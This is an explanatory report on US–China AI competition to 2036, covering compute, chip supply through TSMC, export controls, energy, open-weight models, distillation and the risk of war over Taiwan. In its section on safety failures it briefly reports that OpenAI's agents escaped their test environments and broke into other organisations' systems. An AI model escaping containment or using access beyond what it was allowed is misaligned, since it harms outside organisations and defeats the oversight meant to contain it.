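# US–China competition in artificial intelligence, a possible change of lead by 2036, and the danger to Taiwan

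## The two rivals, Taiwan, and what an AI lead is

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Most of the chips behind the American lead come from one company's factories in Taiwan, a self-governing island democracy of about 23 million people. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force, so the competition over AI is now linked to a dispute that dates from 1949.

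Could the American lead in AI grow, disappear or pass to China by the end of 2036? How would each outcome affect the balance of power in Asia and the likelihood of a war over Taiwan? The answers depend a good deal on what "lead" means, which depends on how companies build AI models.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. "General" means that the same model can write a program, translate a contract and work through a physics problem. Because newer models keep overtaking older ones, people usually express the gap between the two countries as a lag, the time one country's models take to reach a level of ability that the other's have already reached.

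A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer gives the model a stretch of text, has it guess what comes next, adjusts the numbers so that the next guess is slightly better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

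All that arithmetic runs on specialised chips. Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), ranks them as the most important physical input to AI, and one chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Computing power, or compute, is the total calculating capacity of the chips available. At the end of 2025 the world had the equivalent of about 17 million H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, and Stanford HAI estimates that the stock had more than tripled every year since 2022. Developers need compute to train a model and then to run it for users. Within months, answering users' questions can take more energy than training the model did. A country short of chips may therefore have weaker models, or good models that it can't offer to many people at once.

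The chips need electricity. AI data centres worldwide had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly what New York state uses at peak demand.

Data is a less certain constraint. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has projected that developers will use up the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have responded by cleaning the text they have, licensing more, and generating text with other models. Some also train on the outputs of a stronger competitor's model, a practice called distillation.

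The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017. China leads in AI publications and citations. It produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. These figures make it hard to argue that China lacks good engineers, though they don't show which country has the better ones.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. The US and China raise and direct the money differently. The Brookings Institution's *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (2026) describes American work as driven by private investment and China's as driven by state planning.

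### Open and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in requests. It can watch how people use the model, charge for each request, and cut off anyone it likes. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't withdraw the weights once they are released, and users can retrain the model for purposes the developer never intended.

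Closed access is now the most common arrangement. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, developers offered 45 only through this kind of paid connection. Open-weight models are also less open than the name may suggest, because developers usually keep secret how they trained them. Developers published the training code as open source for just four of the 95 models.

Chinese companies tend to specialise in open-weight models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* describes how Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, unsettled Washington and Wall Street, and how open-weight Chinese models have become a cheaper alternative for companies with large AI bills. Open weights complicate the idea of a national lead, because American firms and the Chinese army can both download and run models made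 in the other country.

### Four kinds of lead

Somebody who says that America leads in AI, or that China soon will, could have any of four things in mind.

An AI lead usually means having the best model. The United States is ahead by this measure, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports a common view that the margin is a matter of months, though nobody can measure it exactly. American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30, but these counts reflect how active the two industries are and are only weak evidence of whose top model is better. Public rankings also miss any model that a developer keeps to itself or shares only with chosen partners.

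A lead in computing power is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production figures to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, a ratio of about seven to one. China's share includes the chips it makes itself. These shares only approximate what each side can use, because they measure where the chips are located and companies can rent chips in other countries. Counts of data centres, also sometimes cited, are too crude to be useful because they give a small facility the same weight as a giant one. By that measure, the United States has 5,427 and China has 449.

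A country can also lead in diffusion, the economists' term for the spread of a technology into everyday work. A shipyard or a hospital seldom needs the world's best model, but it does need a cheap one that is good enough and staff who know how to use it. In its report on the contest, the American bank JPMorganChase puts the United States ahead in frontier models and advanced computing power, and describes China as pushing hard to spread AI through its whole economy, helped by low-cost models and a vast energy system. People argue so much about who leads in diffusion partly because there is no agreed way to measure it.

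Military use is a separate matter. An army can't use a model on a company's server to help a missile battery until it has connected the model to its sensors, tested it, and taught officers when to trust it. A drone that has to recognise a ship may carry a small specialised program far from the frontier. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the general point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. It says that even a country that built AGI first would gain no wealth or influence until it applied the technology at a bearable cost. It treats new military capabilities and economic growth as two routes from AGI to power.

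These leads reinforce one another. More computing power makes a better model more likely, and wide use brings in revenue to buy more chips. But the two countries can hold different leads at the same time. Suppose that in 2033 American laboratories still have the best model, while China's factories and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use AI more heavily than anyone else's. Which country was ahead would then depend on the kind of lead being measured, and for Taiwan, military use would probably matter most.

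### Why American chips come from Taiwan

Nvidia sells more AI computing power than any other company, but it doesn't manufacture its chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a paper from IAPS, divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia designs the circuits and sends the plans to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The foundry builds the circuits in layers on discs of silicon. Packaging then joins the finished processor to stacks of fast memory so that data can move between them quickly. On an H100, six memory stacks surround the processor.

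One foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes almost every leading AI chip, and Stanford HAI describes it as a single point of dependency for the whole industry. The chips' memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

The designers compete for space in the same factories, so competition among them doesn't spread the risk. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* shows all the main families of AI chips, including Nvidia's, AMD's and Google's, converging in 2026 on a single generation of TSMC's manufacturing technology, N3. OpenAI also turned to TSMC for its own chip.

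Packaging is a separate bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's capacity in CoWoS, the advanced packaging method that joins processor and memory. They took a similar share of the fast memory, but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies, the small pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. Most of the world's advanced silicon therefore went into other products, and the main limits on AI chip production were shortages of packaging and fast memory. A new factory that only fabricates processors would not ease either shortage.

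The designers have some alternatives to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Samsung also runs a foundry, and TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. But a newcomer would need decades of accumulated skill, highly specialised machines and a great deal of capital. The designers also depend on other companies in Taiwan. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, draws on 150 partners there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

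TSMC itself depends on machines from the United States and its allies. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that Washington has used this dependence since 2022 to stop the company from selling advanced chips to China. These rules and those on chipmaking machines are the export controls that come up in nearly every argument about the American lead.

### Taiwan's unsettled status

China's Qing Empire gained control of Taiwan in 1683 and ceded it to Japan in 1895 after losing a war. When Japan lost the Second World War in 1945, the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took over the island. In 1949 the Communists won the Chinese civil war and founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing, and the defeated government retreated to Taiwan. The island has had a separate government ever since. That government ruled by martial law for decades, until 1987, and voters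 first elected a president directly in 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, sets out this history.

The People's Republic has never controlled Taiwan (Congressional Research Service, 2026, companion briefing on the island's defence), but it regards the island as a part of China that it has yet to recover. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has promised to strive for peaceful reunification but refuses to renounce force. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry. The Council on Foreign Relations piece argues that Beijing would want the island whatever its economic value, and that the AI contest has raised the stakes mainly for Washington.

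Until the end of 1978 the United States recognised the government in Taipei as the government of all China. On 1 January 1979 it switched recognition to Beijing. It "acknowledges the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China but does not endorse it. Beijing's "one-China principle" holds that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China's territory". The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) distinguishes this from the American "one-China policy", under which Washington recognises only Beijing and deals with Taipei unofficially. Washington takes no position on who has sovereignty over the island and regards the matter as undetermined, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan*.

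Ending recognition also meant ending a defence treaty that had been in force since 1955. Congress replaced it with a weaker commitment, the *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979), which declared that the United States would supply Taiwan with defensive arms and keep up its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The act also declared that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, would be of "grave concern". This plainly covers a blockade, which cuts off an island's sea and air traffic by force. The act does not promise that the United States will fight. If danger arises, the president and Congress are to decide on "appropriate action".

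This silence is called strategic ambiguity, and it is meant to restrain both sides. Beijing can't assume that America would stay out of a war, and Taipei can't assume that America would rescue it if it declared independence. Critics think the policy is outdated. The Brookings Institution's *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* urges Washington to re-examine policies that it adopted when relations with China seemed to be growing closer.

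Joe Biden and Donald Trump have pushed the policy in opposite directions. Biden pledged more than once to defend Taiwan. When a reporter asked Trump in May 2026 whether he would, he answered that only he knew. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) argues that this reply cast new doubt on a commitment others had assumed existed, at least in the event of an unprovoked invasion. Trump has also held up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it a negotiating chip with Beijing. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reported in November that he still had not approved the package.

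Trump's officials maintain that US policy on Taiwan has not changed, as the American envoy to Beijing did in September, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026). They have a case on the formal wording. After Trump and Xi met in November, China's state news agency reported that Trump said the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). That is the traditional American phrase. Beijing would like Washington to say it "opposes" independence, which would align the United States with China's position.

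### Four views of the next ten years

Analysts disagree about who will lead in 2036 and about whether having the best models is what matters most. Some expect the United States to stay ahead because the best models need the most computing power, and America and its allies control both the best chips and the machines that make them. Others expect China to catch up or pull ahead because its engineers, electricity and growing chip industry will eventually make up for what export controls deny it. A third group thinks the country that uses AI most widely in its economy and armed forces will gain more than the country that develops the best model. Some worry less about who wins than about the shift in power itself, because a government that expects to be weaker later may be tempted to start a preventive war now, even though nobody is about to attack it.

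## The view that computing power will keep the United States ahead

People who expect the United States to stay ahead usually begin with its advantage in chips. Models improve when developers use more computing power, and America and its partners control most of the supply. Capable models have also begun to help develop their successors, so the country with the most computing power may be able to turn a small lead into a large one. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes this argument, as do many of the people in Washington who want stricter export controls.

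### More chips, better models

AI researchers have found that a model's performance improves fairly predictably as its developer trains it with more computing power and data. They call these patterns scaling laws. Anthropic attributes most of the past gains in AI to increased computing power.

Better methods also improve AI, and a country might use them to make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic argues, however, that developing them takes chips too. Researchers have to test their ideas for better training methods, and many ideas fail, so a laboratory that can run more experiments will probably find more improvements. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that a new method narrows the gap only if it helps laboratories with few chips much more than laboratories with many. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has devised and published several good methods, but a rival with ten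 times as many chips can use them too and keep its advantage.

China may not need as many chips as America, though. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China needs only enough to match the largest single training run. At the time that meant about 100,000 chips, which China had, and CSIS thought China might keep up as American companies moved to 300,000 or 500,000. But if current trends continue, training one frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030. By this reasoning, America's advantage in computing power will matter more at the end of the decade than it has so far.

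### Who has the compute and the money

The gap in computing power is wide and seems to be growing. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. The Taipei journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported that the American share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average AI chip in China has roughly half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the United States to have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

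China's share looks smaller still if one counts chips by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. This leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks could make up about a third of China's computing power, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts as their owner's. Estimates of the overall American advantage therefore vary. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (Hoover Institution, November 2026) uses a ratio of about seven to one, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine to one.

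The gap in private investment is larger. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to MeriTalk's account of the Stanford index. Futurism gives the index's figure for China as $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to one. These totals exclude state funding, and Anthropic itself notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips.

American companies also plan to spend far more than Chinese ones on data centres and other AI infrastructure. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. American companies also have more income to pay for further investment. Epoch AI estimated in October that China's six leading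 AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Despite its advantage in computing power, the United States has a surprisingly small lead in the models themselves. The Next Web (2026) reported that in March the best American model was less than three percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one on the public ranking that Stanford used. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to Chinese laboratories smuggling chips, renting them outside China and distilling American models. The AI Futures Project gives a simpler explanation, that a model benefits only from the compute a single project can gather, and both countries split their chips among many companies. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If Beijing pooled most of China's chips in one national project, that project might have as much compute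 as a leading American laboratory.

### How a lead could feed on itself

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes it as a spectrum. Laboratories have used AI for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently. At the far end, models would build their successors with no human involved, which Rhodium says is not yet possible but may be near.

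Compute matters more as a laboratory moves along this spectrum, because more chips then let it run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and thinks that with equally good models it might do research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is only about the square root of the compute ratio, because research doesn't divide fully into parallel tasks and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

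That lead grows, but it doesn't yet compound. To grow by more in the second year than in the first, the better model must also make its owner's research faster. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each new model has to speed up research enough to outweigh this, and chip counts don't show whether it will.

Some who hold this view expect the process to end in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its owner could overpower any rival before the rival could catch up. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized the idea in Washington with his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, AGI would arrive by about 2027 and greatly speed up AI research, producing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field, about a year later. Superintelligence would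 then speed up every other science, including the sciences behind weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the series, Aschenbrenner compares the resulting military advantage to that of nuclear weapons.

The last of these steps is much weaker than the rest. More chips might well produce an AI that is better at designing weapons, but an army still has to build the weapons, test them and train people to use them, and a nuclear-armed rival would be watching. RAND, an American research organisation, contrasts two positions on how long an AGI lead would last. In one, AGI spreads like earlier technologies, and rivals invest and imitate until the early advantage wears away. In the other, the leader can use AGI to make its lead permanent. RAND observes that people often argue from competing intuitions, with no shared way to tell a temporary gain from a lasting one.

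### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic takes a less extreme position than Aschenbrenner. In a paper dated 14 May 2026, it describes a continuing contest over the best models, their use at home, their sale abroad and each country's political stability, and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. It still assumes that transformative AI, which it calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", will have arrived by 2028, and that compute matters more than any other input. In its account, Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, and lack only the chips and the money to buy them.

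In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios, Washington stops the smuggling, renting and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028, and the lead is growing. Most of the world relies on American AI. The United States uses its lead to strengthen its cyber defences and to bargain with Beijing over AI safety, and Anthropic expects the advantage to deter aggression.

In the other scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing puts them to work faster in the economy and the armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres around the world, and the balance of power shifts towards China.

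The paper's introduction describes this second future as one in which China may be "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself China is still slightly behind. Today it is also behind by roughly a few months. So Anthropic is really warning that today's gap would be much too small once AI is far more powerful, especially if China is better at using what it has.

Anthropic makes three proposals:

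- Close the gaps in export controls by acting against smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and the sale of chipmaking equipment.
- Punish distillation and help American laboratories to detect it.
- Promote exports of American AI.

In November the Commerce Department acted on part of this by issuing a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres, according to Rhodium Group.

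The company sells closed models in competition with cheaper Chinese ones, so it would profit from all of these measures: fewer chips for its competitors, barriers to copying its models and US government help in finding customers abroad. Its claims about compute agree with Epoch AI's independent estimates. Its claim that distillation and evasion explain how Chinese laboratories keep up deserves more caution, because Anthropic is accusing its own competitors and outsiders can't easily check how much each contributes. Chip sellers have the opposite interest. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued that tighter controls would only push China towards self-reliance. Such controls would also have reduced Nvidia's sales.

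### The case for withholding chips

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), makes a case for chip restrictions that doesn't depend on transformative AI arriving by 2028. It argues that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, can't catch Nvidia, and that even a hundredfold increase in its production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. The hundredfold claim looks overstated, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce a little less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and a hundredfold increase from near that level would put it ahead of Nvidia. But nobody expects Huawei to grow that fast, and both estimates show an enormous gap.

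CFR's point about American sales is stronger. It calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Chris McGuire calls export controls the only American tool that can slow China's AI development. Two of his CFR colleagues give less importance to the race at the frontier. In the same collection, Michael Horowitz doubts that superintelligence is imminent and puts more weight on adoption, and Jessica Brandt compares the contest to a decathlon.

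Rhodium Group has estimated how much American policy could change the ratio of compute in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms.

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent American compute through US cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and rentals | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

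The United States keeps more computing power than China in every case estimated. But strict export controls combined with fast Chinese chip production give the same ratio of US to Chinese computing power in 2030 as loose controls combined with slow production. By then, China's own chip production could matter as much as any US policy. The estimates stop in 2030, six years before 2036.

### Does AI already speed up AI research?

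AI now does much of the work inside American AI laboratories. McGuire and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in September 2025 that Claude was writing the "vast majority" of the code for new Claude models. That December, the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said Claude had written all of his updates to it that month. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. According to an assessment of their letter by IFP, an American think tank, the signatories claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.

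These people see the work at first hand, and a call for the ability to slow AI development isn't an obvious sales pitch. But a laboratory can give all its programming to AI and find that something else now delays its researchers, so the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

The computing power available for experiments may well come to limit AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI progress on the assumption that computing power, rather than the supply of human or AI researchers, limits the discovery of better methods. If so, adding millions of AI researchers would achieve little without more chips to test their ideas, and software alone could not produce runaway progress. The paper states that its model fails if this assumption is wrong.

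This bottleneck would prevent an explosion, but it would not help China catch up. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If both countries' compute grew at that rate, China, starting from a seventh of America's, would take about two years to reach America's present level. America's compute would also have grown sevenfold by then, so its lead would stay at about two years rather than compound.

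The supply of chips could also slow the leaders down. OpenAI and Anthropic can expand faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they could do this for a few years, after which further growth at that pace would require a transformation of the economy. New chips add to a lead only if there are data centres to house them and electricity to run them. Anthropic concedes that China has abundant electricity, while new data centres in the United States face a growing backlash, according to Rhodium Group.

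Safety failures have also caused delays. Parrack lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that set OpenAI back by weeks or months in 2026, after its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Parrack thinks America could deliberately slow its research without losing its advantage, because its lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in model quality.

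### If the lead doesn't compound

America's compute would still be valuable if the two countries' models were equally good. Parrack argues that with nine times the chips, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its companies and armed forces. This argument is more secure than the one about compounding because it doesn't depend on how fast AI can improve itself. It does depend on Americans finding useful work for all those AI workers.

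Theft is a more serious problem for this view. A model's weights are a file, and a spy who copied them would give China in a day a model that had taken an American laboratory months to develop. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal weights, copy research secrets or distil models, and doesn't think the laboratories are on course to protect themselves from a determined government. China would still need chips to run a stolen model at scale, so theft would erase the lead in models but not the lead in compute.

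The argument also depends on when transformative AI arrives. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that in January 2025 Amodei predicted it for 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's paper now gives 2028. If it does arrive by 2028, America will still have several times China's compute, and Chinese chipmakers will still be far behind. A later date would give China more time to build factories and power stations. The AI Futures Project, which expects America to win an early contest, thinks China would be in a stronger position if the decisive period came in the 2030s instead.

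## The view that China will draw level or pass

People who expect China to catch up or take the lead usually accept that the United States has far more computing power today. They doubt that this advantage will last, because China has more electricity, more factories and more engineers, and its companies have learned to build good models with fewer chips.

Li Cheng, a scholar at the University of Hong Kong, and two co-authors argue in a June paper, described by Chow (2026), that Beijing could end American dominance of AI within 10 to 20 years. They put the United States far ahead in advanced chips and data centres, and China clearly ahead in energy and in practical uses of AI. They think the gap in models is narrowing to "a manageable range". Their forecast covers 2036 to 2046, so it could be right even if the change comes after 2036. American dominance could also end with the two countries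 level rather than with China ahead.

Some Americans share the worry. In *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership*, John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution warns that the US has a shrinking opportunity to lead in technology. He argues for parity with China, a much more modest aim than the growing lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. China's leaders want faster AI development and technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

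### Electricity, and the chips to use it

China's clearest advantage is in electricity.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand in 2025 | 10,573 TWh | 4,536 TWh |
| Increase over 2024 | 503 TWh | 131 TWh |
| Demand per person | 7.5 MWh | 13.1 MWh |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | about 550 GW | 53 GW |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. The demand figures come from Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), except the American total, which comes from Switchgear Magazine's account of it. The capacity figures come from China's electricity industry association, as reported in Webull's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*, and from the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

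The ten-to-one ratio in new capacity exaggerates the difference. Wind and solar made up about 80% of what China added, and they produce far less than their maximum output for much of the time. Growth in demand is a fairer comparison, and China's demand rose by just under four times as much as America's. Construction in the United States is also speeding up. Developers there plan to add 86 gigawatts in 2026, though 28% of that is battery storage, which doesn't generate electricity.

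Even so, American companies struggle to get power where and when they want it. Rui Ma, who founded the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the Chinese industry in 2025 and told Fortune (2025) that people there treat electricity for data centres as a "solved problem". Ma admits to not being an energy expert, but American executives also complain about getting power at home. *AI's bottleneck is power* (Ma, 2025) recounts that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in autumn 2025 that the company was short of power rather than chips. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* argues that countries that can quickly bring power and computing together are on course to overtake the United States.

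A shortage of chips, not electricity, is holding back AI in China. All the AI data centres in the world at the end of 2025 would use about 260 TWh if they ran at full capacity for a year, roughly half of what China added to its electricity use in 2025 alone. Yet China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. More power stations won't produce better models until China has more chips to run.

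Abundant power makes inefficient chips more usable. Ma points out that Chinese chips are relatively inefficient, so each answer from a model costs more to produce. But cheap electricity saves little compared with the price of good chips. An Nvidia H100 draws about 700 watts, so a year's electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs around $600, while the chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars.

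Electricity could therefore affect the contest mainly by slowing America down. Ember cites projections that data centres will account for about half the growth in US electricity demand through 2030. If demand kept rising by 131 TWh a year, half of each year's increase would power about 7.5 gigawatts of additional data centres running continuously. That may not be enough for companies that have been multiplying their computing power every year. If chips sit unused for lack of grid connections, the American lead in computing power will grow more slowly than chip sales suggest, but China would still need its own chips to close the gap.

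### Factories and engineers

Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and American factories about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that this industrial base could become a source of better AI. It describes a process in which machines working in factories and laboratories produce specialised data, developers use the data to improve the models that control the machines, and the better models then have more uses.

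This seems plausible for robots. A model that controls a gripper needs records of real objects slipping and jamming, and the internet has few of those. It is much less clear that such data would help a model write software or do AI research, the abilities that people who expect a runaway American lead care about, so China could lead in robotics and still be behind in general models.

The two countries now spend similar amounts on research. *China now outspends the US on scientific research* (Wagner, 2026) reports OECD figures that put both above $1 trillion a year, with China ahead after adjusting for its lower prices. China also trains more people. Its universities expected 12.22 million graduates in 2025, more than double the number of all degrees awarded in the United States, according to Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking*. But China has about four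 times America's population, so it produces fewer graduates per head, and most of them will never work on AI.

The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China produced more bachelor's and doctoral graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States, and that its numbers were growing faster. The United States still had a larger share of top researchers, many of them from abroad. Non-citizens also made up nearly half of those earning AI-related doctorates at American universities. America's advantage therefore depends partly on whether foreigners keep coming and staying.

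DeepSeek suggests that China can now manage without its researchers going to America. Rogelberg (2026) describes a study of the people behind the company's five main papers. About a quarter had studied in the United States, and most of those had gone back to China. The study calls this a "one-way knowledge transfer" and argues that export controls can't address it. DeepSeek is unusually good and may not be typical, but a frontier laboratory needs hundreds of excellent researchers rather than millions of graduates, and China evidently has enough to staff several.

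### Doing more with fewer chips

Chip shortages give engineers a reason to get by with less computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with an earlier version of the export controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar response across Chinese research. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers shifted their attention, relative to Americans, towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them without retraining every parameter. The timing is consistent with scarcity driving the change, but the study can't show that the controls caused it.

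The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission credits Chinese laboratories with advances in model design and training that are now standard in the industry. This is strong evidence that China does more than copy, even though American companies now use the same methods.

The most famous example of Chinese thrift is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending to train V3, which made American budgets seem excessive. The figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. US security agencies say it also leaves out the true cost of data taken from American models.

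### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Most leading Chinese laboratories have released their models' weights, which an American company would normally regard as its most valuable property. Xi Jinping endorsed the practice in July 2026, when he called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains why releasing weights also makes commercial sense for a company with too few chips.

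Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 that month, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights are public, cloud companies can run the model on their own machines and serve customers Moonshot would otherwise have to turn away. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Krywko that this lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have paid for.

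K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Just storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s. So although anyone may download K3, mostly large companies will run the full version, many of them on American chips. Export controls can stop Moonshot from buying those chips, but they don't stop other companies from using them to run K3 in a data centre in Virginia.

Free release also attracts users, who can try a model cheaply and adapt it to their own data. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Some users publish improved versions, and Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives.

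Jin and colleagues compared official model releases with versions modified by other developers. The best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals at every size, but the improvement shrank as the models grew. Outside developers therefore help least with the largest models, which determine who is at the frontier.

The developer gives up a good deal in return. A customer who runs K3 on another company's servers may pay Moonshot nothing, and rivals can study the design. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and paid connections, but it has to share the market for K3 with other companies. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) suggests that Chinese developers may be giving up less than it appears, because their models cost much less to train. If training costs keep rising, companies will find it harder to give their models away.

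Beijing might also end the practice. In the speech where he praised open source, Xi also called for monitoring and emergency-response systems for AI. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) examines the tension between these aims. According to Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute in Washington, Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to their most advanced models.

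### Distillation and the dispute over it

American officials attribute China's progress to distillation, the training of a weaker "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train one of Alibaba's models.

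That example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. The American company pays for the computing that finds a good answer, and the Chinese company can train on that answer as often as it likes. Distillation isn't illegal, and developers everywhere use it, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

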